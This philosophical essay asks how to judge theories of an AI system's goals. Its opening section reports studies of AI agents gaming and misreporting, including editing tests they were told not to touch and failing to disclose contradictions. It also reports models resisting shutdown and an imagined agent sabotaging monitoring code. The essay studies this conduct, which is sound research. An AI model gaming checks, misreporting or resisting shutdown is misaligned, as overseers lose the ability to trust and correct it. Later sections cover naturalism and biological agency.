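# How to judge theories of an AI system's goals and agency without ruling out new kinds of explanation

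## What a theory of an AI system's goals and agency has to explain

Developers build a large language model in two stages. They first train a neural network to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of documents, and then train it further, largely by rewarding outputs they prefer, until it answers questions and follows instructions. When they connect the model to tools, so that it can open files, run programs and send messages, people call it an AI agent. The system's behaviour results from training, which adjusts billions of numbers in the network. No one writes a goal into the system the way a programmer writes a rule for calculating tax.

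People who study AI systems explain what the systems do in terms of goals, habits and characters. They might say that a model "wanted" to finish its task, that training taught it to flatter, or that it was playing a part. These explanations compete, and it matters a good deal which is right, especially in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Philosophers have argued for much longer about what it takes for anything, including a cat or a company, to have goals and act on them.

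### Attributions, theories and criteria

A goal is an end that a system's behaviour tends towards, and goal-directedness is the degree to which that behaviour is organised around reaching a goal. A thermostat has a little goal-directedness, and a chess program has rather more. Agency is the capacity to act, as opposed to being moved, but people disagree about what that capacity requires. Few people would say that a thermostat acts, even though it keeps bringing the room back to a set temperature.

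Some writers don't separate goals from agency. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) take agency to mean roughly having preferences about future states, reasoning about consequences, and behaving in ways that bring the preferred states about. They treat "goal-directed" as a near synonym. They acknowledge that neither term has a well-established definition and that these may not be the right concepts to use.

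An explanatory category is a kind of thing or state that a theory uses to explain behaviour. Desires, habits and utility functions are examples. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number that represents how strongly the system favours it.

Attributions, theories and criteria are easy to confuse. An attribution is a single claim about a model, such as "this model wants to pass its tests". A theory is an account of when such claims are true and what follows from them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) contains a simple rule of this sort, that a model's behaviour in a setting is consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as carrying out the corresponding task. The paper adds that several goals may satisfy the rule at once. A criterion is a standard for choosing between theories, such as "prefer the one that predicts best". Two researchers can agree on every observation and still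 disagree about what a model wants because they hold different theories. They may hold different theories because they apply different criteria, with one asking for accurate predictions and the other for a mechanism.

### Why alignment research needs such theories

Before releasing a system, developers test it in conditions they can arrange, but they worry about how it will behave in conditions they can't, such as when it has more resources or fewer people are watching. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an essay on how training selects for some motivations over others, describes why good test results may not carry over. It considers three kinds of system that training might produce. The first pursues reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. The second has an unrelated long-term aim and performs well in training only because that gets it deployed, where it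 can gain power. The third is a kludge, with no overall aim but a patchwork of small drives that happened to score well. In the idealised case, all three do exactly the same things in training, including cheating when that earns more reward, but they behave differently after deployment. The power-seeker may try to disable oversight, whereas the kludge is unlikely to competently pursue a strategy without precedent in its training.

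The basic worry has some experimental support. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first demonstrations of agents that kept their abilities in new conditions but pursued something other than the reward used in training. The agents had learned to pursue a stand-in for the reward, and nobody could have told the two apart under the training conditions.

Choosing the right fix also depends on having the right explanation. *Why did my model do that?* imagines a laboratory catching its coding agent inserting a bug in the code that monitors the agent. This looks like sabotage but could be a mistake, and each would need a different fix. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a later post, discusses a similar case in which a model deletes oversight code. A crude filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough if the model was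 confused, but a model that meant to escape oversight would find a way around it.

Measuring a model's behaviour more widely helps, but it doesn't remove the need for a theory of the model's motives. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) points out that a record of how often a model misbehaved leaves open why it did so. Such a record also doesn't cover situations nobody has tried. To predict behaviour in those situations, researchers have to assume that some features of the tested cases matter and others don't, which is already a small theory. Even a correct theory may not stay correct for long. The essay on behavioural selection concedes that its model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which could change an AI system's motivations and might even be their main cause.

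### A coding agent that edits the tests

The following invented case has competing explanations. A company asks a coding agent to repair a function that calculates discounts. Three of the function's forty tests fail. The engineer tells the agent that the tests are correct and that it must not change them. After two failed repairs, the agent opens the test file, changes the three expected values to match the faulty output, and reports that all tests pass.

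Here are four explanations.

- The agent has the goal of passing tests. Repairing the function was one way to get there and editing the file was another.
- Training reinforced a habit. Edits of this kind often came before a reward, so a failing test now sets them off, with no end in view.
- The agent is playing a character who cuts corners. On the theory that Marks and colleagues defend, a language model learns from its training text to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine what users see. Here the Assistant has turned out to be a slapdash employee.
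- The agent is in a state for which there is no word yet.

The last of these predicts nothing yet, and it needs some content to compete with the others. Suppose, then, that researchers find a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever the agent edits tests. The pattern also appears when the agent has two conflicting documents open, and it fades once the agent has changed whichever one is easier to change. "Wanting consistency" is a poor name for it, because the agent leaves contradictions in its own prose.

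In a changed version of the situation, the company moves the tests to a separate server that returns only "pass" or "fail", but somebody has left the server's administrator password in a configuration file. The job also includes an unscored chore, copying a price list in which two columns disagree. The original invoices are available for checking.

| Explanation | The repair | The price list |
|---|---|---|
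| Goal of passing tests | Uses the password to change the result on the server, even if this takes many steps | Ordinary work, as there is no test to pass |
| Habit | Looks for a test file, finds none, and writes one that the program passes, which has no effect on the result | Ordinary work, as nothing resembles a failing test |
| Character who cuts corners | Makes one quick attempt and claims success | Copies one column without opening the invoices |
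| Unnamed state | Attempts the repair and reports the result accurately | Overwrites one column in the original so that the two agree |

Each row also depends on other assumptions. An agent with the goal of passing tests might overlook the password or expect the engineer to notice. If the prediction fails, a defender of the explanation can give up one of those assumptions instead of the explanation.

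Real agents behave much like the invented one. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system improves its measured score without achieving the intended objective. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave five models 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification, so an honest solution could not pass them all. The two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen in 69% and DeepSeek in 65%, either by editing the tests or by writing a special exception for the contradictory one. The invented case differs in that its tests are correct and the instructions say so. This sets aside a fifth explanation that is strong in real cases, namely that the agent was unsure which instruction took priority.

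### The parts of explanatory success

Explanatory success is how well a theory accounts for observations, predicts new cases, and describes what would have happened under different conditions. Covering a wider range of cases and being simpler also count in a theory's favour.

Fitting the observations is the easiest part. All four explanations fit the edited tests because each was designed to fit them. Fitting gets harder as observations accumulate. In the experiments by Ozer and Nti, GPT-5.6 had never endorsed a shortcut when asked about workplace dilemmas, and then cheated in most of the coding tasks. In their reasoning, the three models that cheated recognised the contradiction in 95% of episodes, but their final reports clearly disclosed it in 27%. A careless but honest character doesn't fit that record. A character who professes higher standards than he follows does, but fit alone proves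 little when it's so easy to substitute one character for another.

A wrong theory can fit known behaviour more easily than it can predict new cases. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an investigation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that was told to add an automatic check to a software library and then save a file. Old errors in the library made the check block the save, and in 13% of runs the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. The investigators suspected something like laziness. If so, the rate should fall smoothly as they reduced the number of errors, and it did. If the model had sincerely thought it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have recommended this when asked about the problem in the third person, but it never did. The investigators also tested whether the model knew the developer would disapprove, by letting it choose how much of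 its work a reviewer would see. It never chose the narrower review more often after bypassing the check, but they treat this result with caution because the model may have recognised the test or misunderstood it. *Model Incrimination*, which covers the same case, accepts that nobody has independent access to the true reason for a model's action, so it relies on agreement between separate experiments.

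A theory should also say what would have happened if things had been different. If it cites a cause, it should imply what happens when that cause is removed. Ozer and Nti added one sentence to the instructions, stating that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test, and the models did not cheat in any of the 280 episodes. (Two of the seven models in that run had not cheated before, so the evidence comes from the other five, and Ozer and Nti had not preregistered this comparison.) This result is a problem for the simplest version of the goal explanation, in which the agent's goal is to pass all the tests. The instructions still said that the task counted as accepted when all the tests passed, so an agent with that goal had as much reason to cheat as before. Changing the goal to "finish the job as the user understands it" would rescue the explanation, but that is a different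 and much less alarming goal.

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, changed other features of the situation. Eight models worked on programming problems with defective tests, and overall they hacked in 23.6% of runs. A written policy against hacking, which forbids editing the tests or writing in canned answers, lowered the rate to 9.7%. A tool for reporting the defect lowered it to 15.0%, and the policy and tool together lowered it to 5.3%. A brief instruction not to hack, with neither the policy nor the tool, lowered it only to 16.9%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, because its hacking rose when it had only the policy or only the tool, and fell when it had both. None of the four explanations would have led anyone to expect that.

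A dispute over shutdown shows how much can depend on such variations. Several models have interfered with a mechanism for switching them off, which looks like self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* traced this behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro to a misguided attempt to finish its main task, and the resistance vanished once the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, agrees that the clarity of the instruction matters. But models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions before a conversation. If confusion about priorities were the whole explanation, models should have obeyed more often when the instruction was in this more authoritative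 place.

The main strength of the character explanation is the range of behaviour it can explain. Models trained to write insecure code sometimes also begin to express a wish to harm people, which we wouldn't expect if they had only learned a habit of writing bad code. Marks and colleagues explain that slipping vulnerabilities into someone's code is what a malicious person would do, so the training shifts the Assistant towards malice. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, writing it no longer suggests malice, and the wider change doesn't occur. The danger is that a theory this broad can be made to fit any result. When a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry", for example, Marks and colleagues say that the underlying network is simulating the character badly. But they also name evidence that would count against their theory, such as behaviour extremely unlike that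 of any real or fictional person.

An economical theory explains a lot with few assumptions, so a theory that adds a new desire for every new observation has no economy. The post on the Kimi investigation includes both economy and range in its definition of a motivation, which is a simple, easily described factor that helps to explain behaviour across many contexts. I think this is the sensible default, but how easily a factor can be described depends on the language used to describe it.

 

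*From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* illustrates the difficulty with the example of an author's style. A list of the author's favourite words and typical sentence shapes loses most of how they interact. A model's particular way of flattering users might similarly mix approval-seeking, obedience and uncertainty in a way that has no short English description, yet be quite simple to describe in terms of the model's internal activity. If we prefer theories that are simple to state in English, we therefore favour explanations based on a goal, a habit or a character over those based on an unnamed state before anyone has run an experiment.

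The five parts can also conflict, and there is no agreed way to weigh them, although researchers have proposed formal measures of how well a goal fits behaviour. Some philosophers would add the condition that a good explanation cite only what the natural sciences recognise. The disagreement among alignment researchers is more practical. Marks and colleagues think their theory has the advantage of narrowing the search for causes of dangerous behaviour to familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. If they are right, looking for unfamiliar causes is mostly a waste of effort, but researchers who test only for familiar traits may never find out if the theory is wrong. The essay on the science of motivations advises against committing to any set of basic categories yet, and new candidates for language models have begun to appear. It remains an open question whether anyone can apply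 the standards of explanatory success without first deciding which of the four kinds of explanation to allow.

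## Methodological and ontological naturalism

Naturalism is a family of views that tie philosophy closely to science. Most philosophers who call themselves naturalists leave ghosts and immaterial souls out of their explanations, but they agree on little else, and the word has no precise meaning. David Papineau, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007), separates an ontological claim about what exists from a methodological claim about how to find things out. The distinction matters for explaining AI systems because an ontological rule can disqualify an explanation before anyone has tested it, which a methodological rule should not do.

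### Two claims under one name

Ontological naturalism is the view that only natural things exist. In Papineau's more exact version, everything in space and time is either physical or made up of physical things. Philosophers usually call this narrower claim physicalism. It applies to minds, organisms and companies, so a company is only its staff, buildings and records and the way they are arranged.

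Methodological naturalism is the view that we should settle questions about mind and agency by the methods of the sciences, and accept whatever entities those methods support. Papineau applies the view to philosophy as a whole. He holds that philosophers and scientists both want substantial knowledge of the natural world and have to get it from experience. He concedes that new observations rarely settle a philosophical question, because philosophers typically have all the data they could want and can't see how to fit them together. We should still judge a theory that does fit them together by how well the evidence supports it.

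The classic text is by Quine (1969), in *Epistemology Naturalized*, which is about how our knowledge of the world rests on evidence. Earlier philosophers had hoped to derive science from sense experience, or at least to translate every scientific sentence into talk of sense experience. Quine argued that both projects had failed. The derivation fails because even a modest generalisation covers more cases than anyone has observed. The translation fails because a single theoretical sentence usually has no observable consequences of its own. Only a large block of theory has them, and when a prediction goes wrong we learn that something in the block is false but not which part. (This is why a defender of the goal explanation of the coding agent can always blame some other assumption.)

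Quine therefore proposed to study how people actually get from sensory stimulation to a theory of the world, which makes the theory of knowledge part of psychology. He argued that the apparent circularity of using science to study science is a problem only for people who still hope to prove science from the outside. He borrowed Otto Neurath's image of a sailor who has to rebuild his boat while staying afloat in it.

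Methodological naturalism doesn't entail ontological naturalism. Newton's mechanics set no limit on the kinds of force in nature, so early Newtonians posited mental and vital forces alongside gravity and magnetism. They were wrong about those forces, but it wasn't unscientific to propose them. Quine accepted numbers, which have no location in space, because he thought our best scientific theories couldn't do without them. David Chalmers holds that consciousness is a fundamental, nonphysical feature of the world, a view he calls "naturalistic dualism". He compares his proposal to James Clerk Maxwell's introduction of new basic laws for electromagnetism after many attempts at a mechanical explanation had failed. Chalmers may well be mistaken, but he argues for a new basic property much as a physicist might argue for a new force.

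Ontological naturalism doesn't entail methodological naturalism either. Philosophers who follow the Canberra Plan first analyse an everyday concept, such as free will or knowledge, using their intuitions about imagined cases. They then look for a limited stock of ingredients, physical ones for example, that could satisfy the analysis. Someone can believe that everything is physical and still hold that the first step does not depend on experiments. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science likewise treats physicalism as a position about what creatures are like, which does not imply that psychologists should hand their work over to neuroscientists.

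The success of a method could still be evidence for an ontology. *Methodological Naturalism and Philosophical Naturalism* (2000) defends this link, but uses "methodological naturalism" in a slightly different sense, which comes from debates about science and religion and concerns how scientists explain things. The article grants that the method doesn't logically entail the metaphysics, but argues that the method's record of success makes the metaphysics the only reasonable conclusion. Because this conclusion is inferred from experience, further experience could overturn it.

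### The causal closure argument

Most ontological naturalists rest their case on an argument about causes:

1. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. This is the principle of causal closure.
2. Mental states have physical effects.
3. These effects do not systematically have two separate sufficient causes.
4. So mental states either are physical states or have physical states that realise them.

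Suppose a woman wants a taxi and her arm goes up. By the first premise, something physical in her brain and nerves was enough to raise the arm. If her desire were a separate thing that was also enough, the movement would have had two causes, each sufficient on its own, and so would every arm movement anybody ever made on purpose. If we reject that as absurd, the desire can't be separate from the physical cause.

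Papineau's history of causal closure suggests that naturalists did not simply assume the principle, as they are sometimes accused of doing. The mechanical philosophers of the early seventeenth century thought that only the impact of one particle on another could move anything. Newtonian physics dropped that restriction. In the mid-nineteenth century, physicists accepted the conservation of energy. This still allowed for mental forces, but only if they obeyed strict laws, since a force that arose spontaneously might create energy. Twentieth-century physiologists then studied nerve cells in detail and found no effect that required a force absent from the rest of nature. Explicit arguments for physicalism began to appear in the 1950s, after this work.

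The best-known objection to the first premise comes from quantum mechanics, according to which some physical events seem to have no sufficient cause. Papineau replies that the premise survives if we restate it in terms of chances. Prior physical conditions fix how likely each outcome is, and a separate mental cause would have to change those chances. Other critics claim to have found real exceptions. Raleigh's *The Emptiness of Naturalism* mentions Hendry, who points to discontinuous changes in molecular structure, and Cucu, who points to certain events in neurons. Defenders of closure deny that anyone has observed such an exception, and they would have to show that ordinary microphysics can account for these cases. The dispute is about evidence, and it also matters for theories of agent causation, which hold that the agent itself, and not any event inside it, brings about an action.

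Someone who rejects the second premise can adopt epiphenomenalism, the view that brain states cause both the feeling of wanting a taxi and the movement of the arm, while the feeling itself causes nothing. Papineau replies that nature contains no other example of effects that are never causes. It is also puzzling how anyone could know about, or report, a feeling that had no influence on what she said. The problem is worse for a theory of agency, because a goal that made no difference to behaviour could not help explain it.

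Some opponents of the third premise accept that every deliberate movement has two sufficient causes, one physical and one mental. Their view is consistent, but it requires a double causation that we find nowhere else in nature. Papineau thinks the ordinary standards for choosing between theories count against it.

The conclusion leaves open how closely mental and physical states must be related. Strict identity seems too strong, because if the thought of the square root of two were one particular physical property, every being with that thought would need to have that property, including creatures with very different brains and perhaps AI systems with no brains. Many philosophers therefore prefer to say that different physical states can realise the same mental state.

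Jaegwon Kim and others object that this brings back the double causation, because the desire and the brain state are now different properties that each cause the same movement. Defenders reply that the two causes aren't independent. Once the brain state exists, nothing more has to happen for the desire to exist.

A further proposal is to pick causes that are no more specific than they need to be. If a pigeon pecks at any shade of red, the cause is the tile's redness rather than its particular shade. Likewise, the woman's desire causes her wave, because she would have waved even if a different brain state had realised that desire. The proposal suits software well. A coding agent would edit the same file on any of several kinds of chip, so the voltages in one particular chip poorly explain the edit. But if the desire, rather than the brain state, causes the wave, causal closure as stated is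 false. Papineau suggests repairing the premise by claiming only that prior physical conditions determine the effect by law, whether or not they count as its cause.

### Hempel's dilemma

All of this depends on what "physical" means. In 1980, the philosopher Carl Hempel challenged the claim that the language of physics could serve as the single language of science by asking which physics was meant. Eighteenth-century physicists spoke of "caloric fluid", a supposed substance of heat, and the language of today's physicists will change too.

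Later philosophers turned Hempel's question against ontological naturalism, the claim that everything is physical. Gyenis (2025) gives a careful version in *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel’s dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*. If "physical" means whatever current physics includes, the claim is very likely false, because current physics is incomplete and a better theory will probably include things that are neither in current physics nor dependent on anything in it. If "physical" means whatever future physics will include, nobody can tell what the claim excludes. Future physicists might even add mental properties to their basic list, and then a view that we now call dualism would count as physicalism. Appealing to an ideal physics, defined as one that accounts for everything, is worse, because it makes the claim true by definition.

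Some philosophers reply by accepting the definition by current physics and denying that it does much harm. Andrew Melnyk treats physicalism as an ordinary empirical hypothesis, based on what physicists now agree about, that could turn out to be false. Bokulich (2011), in *Hempel's Dilemma and domains of physics*, argues that mental processes fall well within the conditions where current physics is reliable, so later discoveries in physics won't matter to them. If that holds for brains, it surely holds for computers, which engineers design and build using current physics.

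Another reply is to define the physical negatively. Physicalism is then the claim that no mental property is fundamental. This claim is definite and could be false. It excludes Chalmers's theory but leaves open what else physicists might discover.

In his essay *Hempel's Dilemma*, Daniel Stoljar denies that "physical" must be defined by either current physics or ideal physics. Medieval physicists believed that a thrown stone carries an "impetus", a power that the thrower gives it and that gradually fades. Impetus has no place in current physics or in a true final physics, because nothing has it. Yet it is plainly a physical property. So neither definition captures what people mean by "physical", and the dilemma fails. This seems right, but the physicalist still needs another definition, and Stoljar admits that the concept of the physical still raises difficult problems.

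Gyenis changes the thesis instead of the definition. Any theory distinguishes some pairs of regions of space and time but not others. He claims that physics distinguishes any two regions that one of today's special sciences, such as psychology, distinguishes. If a psychologist would describe the people in two rooms differently, a complete enough physical description of the rooms would also differ. He argues from the history of physics that later theories keep the distinctions earlier theories drew. If so, his claim will hold even if physicists come to believe in different particles or fields. But it covers only the special sciences we have now, so a category that a future psychologist introduces would need its own argument.

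Bokulich's reply is probably enough for explaining AI systems, since nobody expects an undiscovered particle to explain why a coding agent edited a test file. But this safe form of physicalism rules out very few competing explanations, because people who attribute the edit to a goal, a habit or a character all accept that ordinary circuitry produced it.

### What each reading excludes in advance

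The ontological reading excludes immaterial minds, and defenders can fairly say that this exclusion is based on past evidence, not decree. If it allows one mental state to have many physical realisations, it permits any psychological category that something physical could realise, including desires, habits and states that nobody has named.

A stricter version of naturalism, which De Caro (2023) calls "scientific naturalism" in *Between the Placement Problem and the Reconciliation Problem. Philosophical Naturalism Today*, holds that the natural sciences, or perhaps physics alone, set the limits of what exists and what we can know. Its defenders must then find a place for consciousness, moral properties, free will and the fact that thoughts are about things. They can try to reduce these to something scientifically respectable, drop them as chemists dropped phlogiston, or declare them permanently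 mysterious. De Caro finds all three options unsatisfactory. He points out that successful reductions are rare even within science, and that philosophers of chemistry mostly doubt that chemistry reduces to physics. On the strict view, we could accept the coding agent's "goal of passing tests" only provisionally until someone reduced it to something the natural sciences recognize.

Methodological naturalism rules out some ways of reaching a conclusion without limiting in advance what kinds of things can exist. A methodological naturalist gives no weight to revelation or to an unsupported conviction that a machine couldn't want anything, but would accept a new kind of mental state if good scientific work came to require one.

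Raleigh doubts that this amounts to a position, and his argument resembles Hempel's. If "the methods of science" means the methods in use today, the claim that no others are legitimate is surely false. If it means whatever methods lead to the truth, the advice is to use methods that work, which nobody disputes. He sees no interesting interpretation between these two.

A defender can start from Quine's own broad use of the word "science". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* points out that he counted psychology, economics, sociology and even history as science. These fields all check claims against observations that could contradict them, and Quine's account of observation helps make this requirement precise. An observation sentence is one on which all speakers of a language give the same verdict when their senses receive the same stimulation, and the relevant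 group can be a community of specialists. Among programmers, "The agent changed three expected values" meets this standard, but "The agent wanted to pass the tests" doesn't. Researchers can therefore agree on the result of an experiment without agreeing on whether to talk about goals, habits or characters.

Raleigh might well call this a truism too, but people do break it. A follower of the Canberra Plan who began by analysing our everyday concept of a goal would decide what to look for before examining any AI system. They would not look for a state that fits no everyday concept.

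People who reject that approach can still narrow the inquiry without noticing if they treat the vocabulary of present sciences as part of "the methods of science". For example, a questionnaire about ambition and resentment produces scores only for those traits, whatever else is going on in the model. There's nothing wrong with using one, but someone who relies on it alone has chosen the explanatory categories in advance. Physicists before Maxwell had tried and failed to explain electricity and magnetism by the mechanical interactions of matter. If they had treated mechanics as part of scientific method rather than as one theory among others, they would have had to reject his new laws without considering them.

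### Liberal naturalism

Liberal naturalists want to avoid this kind of narrowing without giving up naturalism. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Naturalism and Normativity*, De Caro and David Macarthur require a liberal naturalist to reject the ontological doctrine of scientific naturalism, its methodological doctrine, or both. In his 2023 article, De Caro lists three commitments. Some real things can't be reduced to what science describes but are compatible with it. Some non-scientific ways of understanding, such as introspection and conceptual analysis, are legitimate. And on some questions philosophy differs from science in content, method and purpose, though it shouldn't conflict with science.

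This means that liberal naturalists don't have to fit goals and reasons into the scientific picture, but they still have to explain how a person who acts for reasons relates to the organism that a biologist describes. Some say that these are two unconnected ways of looking at a human being, which makes it hard to see how both can be about the same world. Others say that reasons emerge from complex physical organisation, but calling the connection emergence doesn't explain it. De Caro is more sympathetic to a third answer, global supervenience, which holds that any two physically identical worlds would also be mentally identical. Critics say that this is too weak to account for the unity of the world. De Caro replies that they are assuming a hierarchy in which everything else is traced back to physics, and that liberal naturalists have already rejected this hierarchy.

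The more serious objection is that liberal naturalism allows any entity at all. Descartes's immaterial soul and the creationist's designer needn't contradict any scientific law, so both seem compatible with science. De Caro answers that he means compatibility in a broader sense, which also excludes adding entities in areas that science already explains well. Natural selection and genetics give an excellent account of how species evolve, so a designer would add nothing to the explanation.

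That answer deals with the designer well enough, but it does so by comparing how well rival explanations perform, and the word "natural" adds nothing to the comparison. Barry Stroud made a similar complaint in 1996, that a naturalism that can expand in this way could just as well be called "open-mindedness". Raleigh agrees, and recommends that philosophers drop the word "natural" and ask directly whether a thing exists and what difference it makes.

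De Caro's broader test could also do harm if people apply it too early. All four explanations of the coding agent fit the edited tests, so someone could decide that habit explains the case well and refuse to consider anything new. A designer adds nothing to an account of evolution because that account has survived a great deal of testing. The habit explanation has not, and until it has, the fact that it fits a single episode is a poor reason to rule out new explanations.

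### The state without a name

The fourth explanation of the coding agent's behaviour cites a pattern of internal activity that has no name yet. An ontological naturalist who accepts realisation can accept such a state, because it is activity in a network running on ordinary chips. Its physical basis is the clearest of the four candidates, since nobody has yet found the goal, the habit or the slapdash character inside the machine. But being physical does not make it the right explanation, since a large network contains countless equally physical patterns of activity, and most have nothing to do with the edited tests. A strict scientific naturalist might reject the state because it belongs to no established science, but that reflects how new the proposal is and has no bearing on whether the state caused the agent's behaviour.

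Only this explanation predicts that the agent will overwrite a column of the price list, so a methodological naturalist would check whether it does. Researchers could also suppress the pattern and give the agent the faulty function again. If the agent edits the tests as often as before, that counts against the explanation, even if the pattern is physical. If it stops editing the tests and leaves the price list unchanged, the theory should include the state, even though no textbook mentions it. A researcher who thought that the scientific method allows only a fixed list of motives would have to attribute the same result to a desire for consistency, although that term describes the agent poorly.

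## Two requirements on a naturalistic account of agency

Biologists often explain behaviour by goals, saying for example that a bacterium swims towards sugar to feed, or that a white blood cell chases the bacterium to protect the body. Neither has a mind, so philosophers of biology ask whether these explanations are good science or just a convenient way of talking. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fermín Fulda (2025) proposes two requirements for any naturalistic account of agency. He was writing about organisms, but his requirements are general enough to try on a trained neural network.

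### Causal location and explanatory indispensability

Agents cause physical events whenever they act. If causal closure holds, something physical must make them agents. Fulda concludes that an account of agency has to identify what this is without mentioning goals or purposes, a requirement called causal location. Explaining a bacterium's swimming by its drive to stay alive would fail this requirement, because the drive is what needs to be located.

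The other requirement, explanatory indispensability, is that agency do explanatory work that we would lose by dropping it. If the chemistry of the cell explained everything that the goal of feeding explains, biologists could stop mentioning the goal. (The philosopher Christian List relies on a similar idea when he argues that agency is real because our best explanations of behaviour can't do without it.)

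Meeting both requirements at once is hard. The more fully someone explains behaviour in terms of molecules, the less seems left for agency to explain. Fulda responds that causal and goal-based explanations answer different questions about the same behaviour.

### How a goal explains

A causal explanation tells us that an effect would not have happened without its cause. A teleological explanation also concerns what would have happened if things had been different, but the pattern is another one. To say that a system did something in order to reach a goal, according to Fulda, is to say that, other things being equal:

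- if reaching the goal had required a different means, the system would have used that means instead;
- if the system had had a different goal, it would have done what that goal required.

A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns left when the gazelle turns left, and would have turned right if the gazelle had. An observer can test whether the cheetah's goal explains its behavior by varying either the circumstances or the goal while keeping the other fixed. The goal also sets a standard for the behavior. A cheetah that turns left when the gazelle goes right has made a mistake, whereas a falling stone can't make one.

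When a bacterium swims up a glucose gradient, a causal explanation describes the molecular pathways that produce the swimming. Fulda thinks this leaves out two things. If one pathway had failed, the bacterium would have used another response from its repertoire, and we can't learn this from a description of the pathway that operated. The fact that the bacterium reaches the sugar is also incidental to the causal explanation. On the teleological explanation, the bacterium needs nourishment and glucose provides it, so the presence of glucose biases the bacterium's mixture of straight runs and random tumbles towards a path to the sugar.

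A mechanist could reply that a complete causal description would include the backup pathways, and would therefore imply what happens when one of them fails. That seems right for any single bacterium. Fulda's better argument is that explanations in terms of goals apply across very different organisms. An amoeba hunting smaller organisms shows much the same pattern of pursuit as the cheetah, although it has no legs, teeth or brain. The mechanist would have to give two long descriptions with almost nothing in common, and would miss the pattern. Whether this makes goals indispensable or merely very useful depends on how much weight we give to an explanation's range and economy.

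The pattern also helps identify a system's goal. Suppose a chemist replaced the glucose with a substance that triggers the same receptors but is not food. If the bacterium swam towards it just as readily, we could say that it was seeking food and had made a mistake, or that its goal had always been just to stimulate its receptors. Researchers who study AI systems face the same choice when a system pursues a stand-in for the reward its trainers intended.

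### The organisational account

Fulda uses the two requirements to judge two existing accounts of agency. One is Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio's organisational account, which defines agency by self-maintenance. *Organisational teleology 2.0* (Bich, 2024) explains its central idea, closure of constraints. A constraint is a structure that channels a process while staying unchanged itself, as a pipe channels water or an enzyme enables a chemical reaction. A living cell makes many of its own constraints, which depend on one another and together keep the cell going. On this account, the cell's basic goal is its own maintenance, and it ought to do whatever it must to go on existing. Agency is the part of this organisation that regulates how the cell interacts with its surroundings, for example through the flagellum that moves a bacterium towards food.

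The account meets the requirement of causal location, because enzymes and membranes are physical things that a chemist can describe without mentioning purposes. It also clearly distinguishes cells from artefacts.

Fulda mainly objects that it gets teleological explanation wrong. Saying that swimming keeps a bacterium alive describes an effect of swimming, but doesn't tell us what the bacterium would have done if swimming had been useless. Defenders can reply that goals are a special kind of cause, and that this is enough to keep biology from reducing to the study of mechanisms. Barandiaran (2025) argues along these lines in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* that self-maintaining systems ground their own form of causality. Fulda himself allows that a scientific analysis may be unable to satisfy every requirement.

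He also objects that the account picks out the wrong goals. An animal that fails to catch an insect has failed at something, but it usually survives. Defenders can answer that a failure need not threaten the system's existence directly, as long as correcting small imbalances helps prevent more serious ones later. This explains the insect case, but it is harder to see how it covers a salmon that swims upriver to spawn and then dies.

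Others worry that the definition lets in too much. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, points out that some lifeless processes seem to qualify, such as autocatalysis, in which a chemical reaction produces its own catalyst. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What Makes Biological Organisation Teleological?*, require the system to constrain itself as well as form a circle of causes, but they admit that the simpler self-organising systems remain controversial. In his later article, Bich concedes that closure of constraints is also too narrow, because it concentrates on how organisms build and replace their parts. He would base biological goals on an organism's ability to control its own internal processes and behaviour.

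### The ecological account

Denis Walsh's ecological account starts from a system's behaviour and leaves its inner workings aside. A goal is a state that a system tends to reach and keep, under many conditions, by choosing from its repertoire of possible responses. It chooses based on affordances, which are the features of its situation that help or hinder it in pursuing its goals. For example, glucose is an affordance for a bacterium only if the bacterium can feed on it.

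This account meets the requirement of explanatory indispensability because it builds Fulda's pattern of counterfactuals into the idea of a goal. But it defines goals, repertoires and affordances in terms of one another, without specifying what physical organisation a system needs to have them. Bich objects that Walsh assumes what the organisational account is meant to explain. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, builds on the ecological account but accepts that the account risks leaving unclear when it applies.

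Its defenders reply that biologists already know enough about the mechanisms of behaviour to be confident that no nonphysical force is involved. They also think it would be a mistake to include a mechanism in the definition, since single cells, animals and perhaps whole colonies may be agents in physically different ways. The definitions are circular, but physicists accept similar circles.

### Viscosity and oxygen

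Fulda traces the disagreement to two grades of naturalism. Under the weaker grade, which he calls scientific emergentism, a thing is natural if it has a place in the physical world and its concept is indispensable to a scientific theory. The stronger grade, scientific essentialism, also requires that the thing be defined by its physical make-up.

Viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flowing, meets the lenient grade. Honey, water and milk consist of very different molecules, but the same theory describes how they flow. Friction between molecules produces viscosity, but physicists define it by the fluid's behavior and other large-scale properties such as density, not by any particular arrangement of molecules. There is no exact number of molecules at which a collection becomes a fluid, so we should expect borderline cases.

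Oxygen meets the demanding grade. An atom is oxygen if and only if it has eight protons, and this inner structure explains how it reacts. A substance that behaved somewhat like oxygen but had a different number of protons would not be oxygen.

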